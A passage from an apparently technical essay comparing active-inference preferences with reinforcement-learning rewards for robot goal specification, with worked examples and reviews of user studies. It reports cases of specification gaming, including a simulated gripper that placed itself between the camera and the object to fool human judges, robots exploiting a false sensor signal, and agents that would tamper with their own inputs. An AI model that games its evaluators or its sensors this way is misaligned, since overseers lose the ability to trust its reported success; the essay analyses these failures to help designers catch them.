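### The nearest thing to a direct test

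Sajid and colleagues also ran an experiment that relates more directly to their claim. They gave three kinds of agent the same incomplete goals, expressed as rewards for two of them and as equivalent preferences for the active inference agent. An episode ended when the agent reached the frisbee, fell into the hole or had made 15 moves. The table shows the average score, with the average number of moves in brackets, for 100 agents of each kind over 100 episodes.

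| What the designer specified | Q-learning | Bayesian reinforcement learning | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 (15) | 39.9 (9.2) | 44.0 (8.7) |
| The hole is bad | 0 (15) | 0 (15) | 0 (15) |
| The frisbee is good | 95.3 (3.6) | 99.7 (3.0) | 99.5 (3.1) |
| The frisbee is good and the hole is bad | 95.6 (3.5) | 99.8 (3.0) | 99.5 (3.0) |

In the second row, the designer penalised the hole but forgot to mention the frisbee, and the agent went round in circles until time ran out, whichever framework the designer used. Active inference therefore didn't bypass the bad specification in this case. The agent even did worse than one with no preference at all, which reached the frisbee out of curiosity in 44 per cent of episodes.

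The frisbee was on one of two tiles and the hole was on the other, but the agent didn't know which was where. The experimenters translated the penalty into a preference for the hole that was one fifth of the preference for a neutral tile, a difference of 1.61 in log preference. Stepping onto either of the two tiles therefore lowers log preference by 0.80 on average and yields at most 0.69 nats of information. By this rough one-step calculation, the agent does best to avoid both tiles. It would have stepped onto one if the preference for the hole had been more than a quarter of that for a neutral tile.

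Sajid and colleagues attribute the circling to the form of the generative model and suggest that different prior probabilities might stop it. If so, the effect of a wrong preference depends on the generative model, which they admit is also hard to write.

No published experiment seems to have compared a physical robot given a deliberately wrong preference with one given the equivalent wrong reward. Torresan and colleagues similarly wrote in December 2025 that the literature has "largely overlooked" how to specify preferences and how they affect inference and learning. Recent studies of robot learning provide only indirect evidence. Merker and colleagues showed in 2026 that a robot learns a misleading reward when its teacher neglects a feature, and *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises methods that reduce a person's judgement of a long task to one overall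 choice. Both concern how robots learn rewards from people, and neither tests whether the same mistake would do less harm under active inference. So for most kinds of error, the comparison has to rest on examples and calculations.

### When the sensor is satisfied but the task isn't done

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes agents trained without a reward function. People compared pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the agents learned from their choices. The method solved Atari games and simulated walking tasks with feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object and instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the people judging it to be holding the object.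 The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as a visual cue.

A goal image could fail in the same way. If the designer photographed a proper grasp with the same camera, a gripper hovering in front of the object might match the photograph almost as well as one that held it. The robot could predict perfectly and still choose the wrong behaviour. Fujii and Murata's robot, by contrast, closed its gripper on nothing because it had wrongly predicted that the ball would be there.

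Suppose a metal pipe under a radiator closes the dock robot's charging contact just as the dock does. The robot can press against the pipe or take the long way round to the dock, which it reaches 70 per cent of the time. The table compares the two plans for a goal specified over the contact signal and for one specified over the robot's location. Lower preference terms are better, and information gain is zero for both plans.

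| | Press against the pipe | Long way round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference term, goal is "contact closed" | 0.105 | 0.796 |
| Preference term, goal is "at the dock" | 2.408 | 0.796 |
| Expected reward for "contact closed" | +10 | +7 |
| Expected reward for "at the dock" | 0 | +7 |

If the goal is defined over the signal, the robot chooses the pipe even when its model correctly predicts that it will be far from the dock. Defining the goal over the hidden state removes this error, because the planner then scores the predicted location. A reinforcement learning designer can make the same correction by calculating the reward from an estimated location. This takes less extra work in active inference because the robot already maintains a belief about its hidden state.

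However, this protection depends on the model. Suppose the wheel sensors leave the robot 5 per cent sure that it is at the dock, and its model assumes that the contact closes 99 per cent of the time there and 1 per cent of the time elsewhere. When the pipe closes the contact, Bayes' rule raises the belief to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.99}{0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.95 \times 0.01} = 0.84$$

The robot will probably stop at the pipe with a flat battery. If the designer had included the pipe in the model, with the contact closing half the time at places like this one, the belief would have risen only to 0.09. Writing the goal over states keeps a robot from knowingly choosing a false success, but the robot can still mistake one for a real success. A standard continuous controller is more prone to this mistake because the goal biases its estimate of the state.

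An agent might also interfere with its own sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered idealised agents that could replace their inputs with any they liked. They argued that agents seeking rewards, goals or accurate predictions would do this, but an agent seeking knowledge would not, because invented inputs would teach it nothing about the world.

In active inference, the robot seeks information as well as its goal, which gives some protection against a false signal. In the pipe example, the false signal improves the preference term by 0.69, so the robot takes the long way round only if that route offers at least 0.69 nats of information. A designer who strengthens the preference to keep the robot on its task weakens this protection, because the false signal becomes more attractive while the value of the information stays the same.

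### When the preference leaves something out

The dock preference covers only two switches. If the robot brushes against a vase on a low stand and knocks it over without closing the bumper switch, its score doesn't change, and the designer sees a successful run in the log despite the broken vase.

A reward function with the same gap has the same result. If a route close to the vase and one that keeps clear of it are both certain to reach the dock, a robot that maximises expected reward is indifferent between them. It may take the clear route by chance, or because that route is slightly shorter.

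In active inference, the omission can do more harm, because an outcome that the designer leaves out of the preference may still be in the robot's model. Suppose the robot's camera can detect whether the vase is standing, and passing close by would knock it over half the time. Observing the result would give the robot 0.69 nats of information. The expected free energy is then $0.105 - 0.693 = -0.588$ for the route by the vase and 0.105 for the clear one. The robot takes the route by the vase, which has the lower value, because it can't predict whether the vase will fall. The same effect makes unfamiliar plans score too well, but here it gives the robot a reason to risk damage.

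To prevent this, the designer has to add the vase to the preference and make breaking it undesirable enough. If $b$ is the preference for a broken vase and $1-b$ the preference for an intact one, the robot takes the clear route when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-b}{b} > \ln 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b < 0.2$$

If a designer thinks of breakage as slightly bad and sets $b$ at 0.3, the vase still gets broken, even though the designer listed the right variable. If the model also leaves out the vase, the robot can't learn anything from it and is indifferent to it again. Improving the robot's model without reviewing its preference could therefore make the robot seek out a risk that it would otherwise have taken only by accident.

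Asking people to choose between runs may not reveal what is missing. One person may prefer a run because it was faster, while another may reject it because the robot passed too close to the furniture. Their overall verdicts alone don't show which aspect mattered, so *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* describes such supervision as ambiguous.

### When the robot can't get what it prefers

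Suppose somebody has closed the study door and the robot can't reach its dock. Every safe plan now ends "elsewhere", with a preference term of 2.41. The planner still selects the best of these plans, so the robot may drive around looking for information or wait in a corner. The preference no longer fits the situation, but to an observer the robot's behavior can look like a fault in the planner.

Rewards have the same weakness, but an unreachable preference is slightly easier to detect. The preference term can't fall below the negative log of the highest preference, which is 0.105 for the dock robot. A best score of 2.41 therefore shows that the robot expects to miss its goal, even if nobody has measured its usual performance. The same test works for a reward function if the designer knows its highest possible value. That value is simple to find when the only reward is a bonus at the end,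 but harder when the designer has added many small rewards along the way.

A noisy sensor complicates the test because it can keep the score above the minimum even when the robot does everything right. In a continuous controller, a blocked arm can also look like a sensor fault. This is partly why Baioumy and colleagues designed their unbiased controller so that engineers can derive the alarm threshold from the sensor's statistics.

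Two reasonable preferences can also be incompatible. The dock robot's owner might add a preference of 0.95 for a quiet room and 0.05 for a noisy one, without realising that the dock's fan is loud when it charges the battery. Multiplying the preferences adds their negative logs:

| | Location | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At dock, fan running | 0.11 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| Elsewhere, quiet | 2.41 | 0.05 | 2.46 |

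The robot now stays away from the dock. Both numbers looked sensible when the designer chose them, and the conflict appears only when the two are added. Adding a noise penalty to a reward function would cause the same problem, so writing preferences as probabilities gives no advantage here. It may also make the designer wrongly confident that separately chosen distributions are compatible.

Preferences may also conflict because they belong to different parties. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* discusses modelling preferences for both the person and the machine. A vehicle, for example, has to keep itself stable whatever its user wants. In such cases it may be right to let one preference override the other, and a designer who forces them to agree could remove a necessary safeguard.

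Sajid and colleagues point out that learned preferences are achievable, because the agent has already observed the outcomes it comes to prefer. This reduces the risk of an impossible goal, but an achievable outcome may still be the wrong one, as with the dock robot that came to prefer being elsewhere.

### When doing nothing is good enough

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have discussed an extreme version of this last error for years. An agent that aims only to reduce surprise should find the most predictable place available, such as a dark, empty room, and stay there. People don't do this, so critics doubt that reducing surprise explains human behavior. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) addressed the objection. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) revived it and added that hunger doesn't solve the problem, since a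 person who sits in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier.

Defenders of the theory have answered that what counts as surprising depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that agents have innate or learned prior beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration, that define what surprises them. Most agents would therefore be very surprised to find themselves shut in a dark room, although *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might not be.

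Sun and Firestone suspect that this answer is empty. They compare it to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that such an explanation would fit any behaviour. Likewise, if people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds, nothing they do could count against the theory.

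This worry is serious for a theory of the mind but less so for a robot. The dock robot's preference is in a file before the robot moves, so a designer can calculate what it should do and compare that with what it does. The designer still has to choose which preference to write. The reply about bats implies that the principle of reducing surprise can't settle that choice, because an agent with a bat's preferences would stay in the dark.

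Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, reply that an agent has to reduce surprise over the long term, so the information gain in expected free energy leads it to leave the room and learn about the world, even if surprise rises for a while. They accept that the approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry, and regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models.

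The dock robot shows how far curiosity can make up for an incomplete preference. Suppose its designer worries only about collisions and writes a preference of 0.99 for an open bumper switch and 0.01 for a closed one. Standing still has a preference term of 0.01, while a drive across the room with a 5 per cent chance of a collision has a term of 0.24. The robot moves as long as a drive offers more than 0.23 nats of information, so it explores a new room and then stops for good. A reinforcement learning robot whose only reward is −50 for a collision would also prefer to stand still, and without an exploration bonus it would have no reason to move even in a new room.

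Information gain therefore reduces this error at first and may hide it in a short test. It also does not lead the robot to the task. In the frozen lake, the hole was as informative as the frisbee for agents without preferences, and they were equally likely to end up at either. Sajid and colleagues expect such an agent to stop behaving purposefully once it has learned an environment that does not change.

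In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark emphasise optimistic predictions, in which an agent assumes that it will achieve a favourable outcome and works out which actions would bring it about. Sun and Firestone had asked why an agent would act when it could remove the mismatch between prediction and observation by changing its prediction. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that this depends on precision, which is the agent's confidence in the prediction. The agent acts on a prediction if its confidence is high and revises the prediction if its confidence is low. For example, a child who considers herself a maths whiz and then does badly may turn the goal back into an ordinary belief and lower it.

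In a robot with an attractor prior, the designer sets the prior's confidence, or precision. If the precision is almost zero, the motors stay idle. The robot then stands still, as in the dark room problem, even though its target is correct. A planner that keeps its preference separate from its beliefs can't lose its goal this way unless it also learns its preferences.

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) use a simulated agent to investigate the dark room paradox. They trace it mainly to the traditional belief that agents should have accurate models of the world, which they reject. An agent with that aim would benefit from a world in which nothing happens. *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) argues that models in active inference serve the agent's goals and can consist of simple links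 between sensing and movement. In *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, Baltieri and Buckley (2017) describe a simulated agent that seeks light and give an example of "pathological" behaviour.

Their reply suits robots well, because an attractor prior is such a model, but it also means that whether the robot leaves the room depends on the goal in the model. An attractor towards the robot's current position would be an equally good model in this sense, but the robot would never leave. Each of these replies explains why a suitable agent leaves, but relies on something that the robot's designer has to supply.

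### Checks for the designer

Most of these errors leave traces that a designer can look for before the robot damages anything:

| Error | What the designer notices | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Something else triggers the goal signal | the contact is closed but the battery isn't charging | compare reported successes with a sensor that the preference doesn't use, such as a charging-current meter |
| The preference omits something important | good scores, but damage or complaints | show people several plans with nearly equal scores and ask which they would reject |
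| Curiosity attracts the robot to a hazard | detours towards things with unpredictable outcomes | make the preference flat and see where the robot goes |
| The goal is out of reach | the best plan's score stays well above its minimum | calculate the minimum in advance and search the model for a plan that comes close |
| Two preferences conflict | the robot stops near the goal or turns back | find the best plan for each preference alone, then score it with both |
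| Doing nothing is good enough | the robot circles or stands still | score the plan "stay here" with information gain set to zero |

The last check would have shown, before any episodes were run, that the frozen lake preference left out the frisbee. With only the hole marked as bad, no plan can score better than staying on a safe tile. For the dock robot with its original preference, "stay here" scores 2.41 against 0.80 for the long way round, so the robot has a reason to move even after it has explored the room.

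A designer can also apply nearly all of these checks to a reward function. In active inference, the calculations require little extra software because the framework provides a model and separate terms for preference and information. In model-free reinforcement learning, the designer may have to train the agent first and watch what it does.

Checks that search the robot's own model can't reveal anything the model lacks. If the model has no pipe under the radiator, no search will produce the plan of pressing against one. If it has no fan, the preferences for docking and for quiet will appear compatible. At least one check has to use information from outside the robot, from a source independent of the signal that may be misleading. The people who judged the simulated gripper were outside the robot, but they relied on a camera view in which the gripper's position was misleading.

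## Whether preferences are easier to specify than rewards

Preferences and reward functions need much the same checks, but one of them could still be easier to write. "Easier" can mean that people find the format natural, that they get it right more often, or that they have fewer quantities to tune before the robot works. A format can be easier in one of these ways but not in another. Most people would find "be at the dock" a natural way to state the dock robot's task, but the robot's route depended on whether a collision had a preference of 0.01 or 0.001.

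### An experiment with goals and rewards

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested how natural people find goals and reward functions, and how often they get them right. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end of the task. A reward function was a table that gave a score to each pair of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase. When the robot acts, it collects that action's scores for all the facts that are true at the time.

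In the three tasks, a robot carried a suitcase across a workspace, the robot stacked blocks, and a battery-powered car had to transport a passenger and recharge. Every action had a predictable effect. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions, so a goal was a selection from a short list, while a reward table had 24 to 35 cells.

Fifteen people watched a video of a robot's behaviour and wrote both a goal and a reward function to produce it. Another fifteen saw a goal or reward function and chose which of three videos matched it. Everyone used both formats on all three tasks, so each group gave 45 answers per format. The participants came from Prolific and earned $18.50 an hour. Twenty-one of the 30 had never taken an AI course, but three of the 15 who wrote specifications described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert.

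A specification counts as correct if the behaviour in the video is among the best ways to satisfy it. It is underspecified if a different behaviour would satisfy it equally well, and leaving something out in this way can cause unexpected behaviour. It is overspecified if it singles out the right behaviour but a goal with fewer facts, or a table with fewer non-zero scores, would too. For example, a goal that lists both "the suitcase is at the drop-off point" and "the robot's gripper is empty" may be overspecified, because the first fact already implies the second. Adding too much can also rule out good solutions that the person hadn't thought of.

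| | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specifications, main study | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Correct specifications, clearer videos | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Correct specifications, one score per fact | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Correct predictions | 42 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Average time to write, main study | 82 seconds | 149 seconds |
| Mental demand of writing, main study (0 to 20) | 9.4 | 12.7 |

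The researchers had expected people to write goals more accurately, but in the main study they did much better with rewards. The most common mistake was to put an intermediate step in the goal. Participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", for example, although the robot had put it down by the end of the video. About three quarters of the wrong goals contained incorrect facts. Only one seems to have left something out. (The paper gives this share as 0.027 per cent, but one of 37 wrong goals is 2.7 per cent.)

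Rani and colleagues ran two follow-up studies. In the first, five new participants saw animations that showed when a fact stopped being true, and the difference between the formats almost disappeared. Goals therefore probably scored low in the main study because participants misunderstood which facts belong in a goal. In the second, 15 people worked only on the suitcase task and gave each fact a single score that applied whatever the robot was doing. They were equally accurate with both formats.

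The experiment doesn't establish that the formats are equally easy to get right. With 10 correct answers out of 15, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 85 per cent, so the experiment could have missed a large difference. The scoring also differed, because the researchers compared each goal with a list of correct facts but accepted any reward table whose best behaviour matched the video. Four of the 21 reward tables counted as correct also allowed other behaviours, whereas a goal that left out a necessary fact was counted as wrong.

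Of the 15 people who wrote specifications, 13 found goals easier than rewards and 11 found them more intuitive. They rated their own performance at 14.2 out of 20 with goals and 10.2 with rewards. If a higher rating means greater success, as the other results suggest, they felt more successful with goals, even though they got goals right only 8 times out of 45. People's sense that a format is natural is therefore poor evidence that they are using it correctly.

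Writing rewards took longer than writing goals in all three specification studies. Some of the extra time may have come from the size of the reward table rather than from having to choose numbers. Rewards took 81 per cent longer in the main study, but only 42 per cent longer when participants gave one score per fact. The second figure comes from different people and a single task, so the comparison is tentative. Predicting behaviour took about the same time with either format.

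### How a preference distribution differs from a list of facts

These results bear only indirectly on active inference, because the goals were lists of facts with no strengths to set. The rewards did have sizes, but multiplying them all by ten would not have changed the best behaviour.

A designer has to specify one more quantity for a preference distribution than for a reward function. If a task has $n$ possible outcomes and every run lasts equally long, adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change which plan is best, so only $n-2$ quantities matter. A preference has $n$ probabilities that must sum to one, which leaves $n-1$. For the dock robot's three outcomes, that means one quantity for a reward function and two for a preference. The additional quantity is the preference strength. A reinforcement learning designer who adds a bonus for exploration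 also has to choose its weight, which makes the totals equal.

The follow-up study with one score per fact came closest to asking people for preferences. If the facts are independent, a score of $r$ for a true fact and zero for a false one converts, at a strength of 1, to a preference of

$$C(\text{true}) = \frac{e^{r}}{1+e^{r}}$$

A score of 2 becomes 0.88, a score of 5 becomes 0.993, and a score of 50 becomes about $1 - 2 \times 10^{-22}$. A participant who gave the facts 50 points each instead of 5 would have produced the same behaviour in the experiment. In an active inference robot, those scores would almost eliminate the influence of information gain. The participants never had to consider this because their robots had nothing to learn.

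The most common mistake, specifying facts that can't both be true, would also have a different effect with preferences. When someone lists both "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "the suitcase is standing at the drop-off point" as a goal, no plan can satisfy it, and a planner can report the failure. Suppose the person instead gives each fact a preference of 0.9. Putting the suitcase down satisfies one preference and violates the other, for a total of $-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1 = 2.41$. Holding on to it also gives 2.41, so the planner scores delivering the suitcase and carrying it around equally and reports no error. The designer could detect the conflict because satisfying both preferences would give a total of 0.21, but would have to know to check.

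Converting a goal into rewards can introduce a number that the goal didn't need. Rani and colleagues propose a reward for each goal fact that is true when the robot ends the task, and claim that this always turns a correct goal into a correct reward function. But their formula also rewards a partly completed goal. Suppose the suitcase should be at the drop-off point and the robot back at its dock, ten moves away, and each fact is worth 50 points. If the robot stops after delivering the suitcase, it gets 50 points. If it drives to the dock before stopping, it gets $100\gamma^{10}$ points, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 34.9 points when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 59.9 when it is 0.95. The robot finishes the task only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.933.

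They also prove that a correct reward function can exist for a behaviour that no goal describes, such as an unnecessary detour. The proof uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good. By their definition, this reward function is correct but underspecified, so the proof doesn't show that rewards can make a robot choose the detour.

The videos also showed participants exactly which behaviour to specify, so they didn't have to anticipate what the robot might do instead, which is a difficult part of a designer's job. Somebody who can translate a video into a table may still forget to account for a vase beside the robot's route. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that they may not hold for larger tasks or for actions with uncertain effects.

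Researchers could test preference distributions directly by showing a third group the same videos and asking for probabilities. The robots would need to be uncertain about something, because otherwise the strength of the preference would hardly matter. Researchers should also record how many attempts people need, since professional designers rarely keep their first version.

### Trial and error by experts

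Even specialists have a poor record of designing reward functions. Rani and colleagues cite *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) for the observation that engineers typically design rewards by trial and error. They cite *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that this process leads to oversights and inaccuracies even among reinforcement learning experts. Serena Booth co-wrote both the second paper and *Goals vs. Rewards*.

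The full title of Booth's 2023 paper names two kinds of error, overfitting and invalid task specification. The dock robot can illustrate both. Suppose a designer gives it 10 points whenever the charging contact closes, and adjusts the other rewards until the robot docks reliably with one learning algorithm. With that algorithm, the robot may never have learned that it can back off and dock again for another 10 points. With a better algorithm, it learns to do this repeatedly. The specification was invalid from the start because it rewarded repeated docking, and the designer accepted it because the rewards were overfitted to the first algorithm's weaknesses.

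The non-experts who did well filled in small tables for predictable tasks, while an engineer may have to specify driving in traffic. Their results are therefore consistent with the record of experts, which shows that rewards are hard to write for realistic tasks. That record favours preferences only if designers can write preferences with less trial and error.

Published active inference robots needed trial and error too. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* describes a household robot whose parameters for avoiding obstacles and joint limits were chosen "to achieve sufficient performance in the test cases". Tuning against test cases can overfit, just as adjusting a reward can, although the paper also evaluates the robot in new apartment layouts.

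However, each attempt at specifying a preference can take much less time and computation. With a hand-written controller, the designer can change a number and run another episode, whereas a learned skill has to be retrained after its reward changes. This advantage comes from having a controller or model that works without retraining. A reinforcement learning agent with a good model of its environment could also plan with a new reward function without learning everything again.

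### What researchers set by hand

The table shows what the designers of five systems preferred and what else they had to supply. The last column covers the comparisons the researchers used to judge their systems. If they tuned their own robot more carefully than its competitor, its better performance wouldn't show that its goal was easier to specify.

| System | What it preferred | Who set the preference | What else people set | Tuning of the comparison |
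|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop arm, *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* | a goal image | researchers | preference strength, length of a movement, number of movement codes, speeds of the slow and fast states, demonstrations | no equal-tuning procedure; separate settings for the diffusion policy |
| Shop robots, Pezzato and colleagues | symbolic conditions, such as holding an object | researchers through a behaviour tree; the robot added missing requirements | effects and requirements of actions, order of alternatives, rules for recognising each condition | no competing robot; researchers counted nodes |
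| Household robot, *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* | a sequence of target poses | researchers, using object positions from the benchmark | attractor strengths, obstacle distances, balance between arm and base, arrival thresholds | extensive training for the baseline, hand-tuning for the new system |
| Unbiased arm controller, Baioumy and colleagues | target joint angles, and sometimes velocities | researchers | precisions, learning rates, control rule and its gains | no equal-tuning procedure |
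| R-AIF, Nguyen and colleagues | learned hidden states and a sparse reward | a network trained on expert runs and successes; researchers set the reward | two decay rates, a cut-off, weights for exploration, amount of expert data | no equal-tuning procedure; expert runs described only for R-AIF |

The quantities in the fourth column aren't equally hard to set. The tabletop arm's networks have 17 listed settings, but most are layer sizes and similar choices that any deep learning system requires. The goal image contains 15,360 numbers (64 by 80 pixels in three colours), but nobody has to choose them individually. The preference strength is a single number, and it determined whether the robot moved a ball or lifted a lid.

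Some settings matter only after the designer adds another feature. In the unbiased arm controller, the variance of the control term doesn't affect the final action as long as the controller has one rule for choosing it. Baioumy and colleagues show how to add a second rule, which supplies an action planned in advance. The controller then combines the two:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sigma_u f_{\text{planned}} + \sigma_{\text{planned}} f^*}{\sigma_u + \sigma_{\text{planned}}}$$

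Here $f^*$ is the action from the original rule, $f_{\text{planned}}$ is the action planned in advance, and the two $\sigma$ terms are their variances. If $f^*$ is 4 newton metres and $f_{\text{planned}}$ is 2, equal variances give a torque of 3 newton metres, and tripling the variance of the planned action gives 3.5. This variance, which the designer could previously ignore, now changes the torque. Designers can add penalties for large or sudden actions in the same way, and each penalty has its own variance.

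The comparisons were also uneven in ways that could have affected the results. For the second benchmark, the tabletop arm's designers kept their own system's settings but gave the diffusion policy a longer history of observations and a shorter sequence of movements to predict. Their system's lead fell from 46 percentage points on the first benchmark to 3 on the second. The tasks also changed, so the new settings may not explain the drop, but the difference shows that a single result is weak evidence about the two approaches.

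R-AIF appears to have had more information than the methods it was compared with. Besides the expert runs, it kept a separate store of successful episodes and drew every second training batch from it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the expert runs as part of their method and don't mention giving them to DreamerV3, the reinforcement learning baseline. R-AIF's higher success rate on some tasks may therefore come from the examples rather than from expressing the goal as a preference.

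### What a goal image or target pose saves

The case for preferences is strongest when the designer would otherwise have to write a shaped reward. To reward the tabletop arm for moving a ball from the dish to the pan, a designer might measure the distance from the gripper to the ball, detect a secure grasp, and measure the distance from the ball to the pan. Each of these terms needs a weight and a sensor or detector. One photograph of the finished scene replaces all of this, and the designer can specify a different task by supplying a different photograph.

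Long tasks make shaped rewards still harder to write. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* lists complicated reward design among the reasons a single reinforcement learning policy often fails at them. One baseline in that study was such a policy. It needed different reward functions for subtasks such as picking and placing, and perfect information about the current subtask so that training could use the right function.

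A designer doesn't have to shape the reward, though. DreamerV3 often succeeded with only a sparse reward, which is as short to write as a goal. With a sparse reward, the robot may take a long time to find its first success, but this slows learning without making the specification harder to write.

Goal images and target poses aren't specific to active inference either. The diffusion policy in the tabletop experiment received the same kind of goal image without turning it into a preference distribution, and ordinary controllers have long accepted target angles. Pezzato and colleagues say the core idea of their behaviour trees, specifying desired conditions and choosing actions while the robot runs, doesn't depend on active inference and would also work with another search method.

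The easiest part of the specification to write in these systems could therefore have been used with a different planner or controller. Active inference adds quantities to tune, such as the preference strength or the precisions of an attractor prior. It also gives a planner a reason to explore without a separate bonus, which may be worth the extra tuning if the robot often has to look for things but helps little if the robot always knows where everything is.

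### Where the remaining work goes

A short goal works only if the robot's model or skills already cover the task, so designers first had to record demonstrations, write sequences of movements or describe actions. Preferences can let a designer reuse this work, but they don't remove it. Pezzato and colleagues say active inference lacked a systematic way to specify preferences that didn't depend on the task, and they propose behaviour trees to provide one. They acknowledge that for a single navigation action, their tree requires the same knowledge of states and actions as a classical one, so their approach saves work only in larger tasks.

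A rough count suggests that describing the actions saves work even on the first task. The shop robots' five actions take 12 probabilities to describe, two for each of their six effects, plus four requirements. With the six nodes of the tree, this makes 22 items, against 27 nodes for the classical tree. A second task of similar complexity that uses the same actions would need only six more nodes instead of 27, bringing the totals to 28 and 54.

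The count assumes that a probability is as hard to specify as a node, which may not be true, and that the second task needs no new actions.
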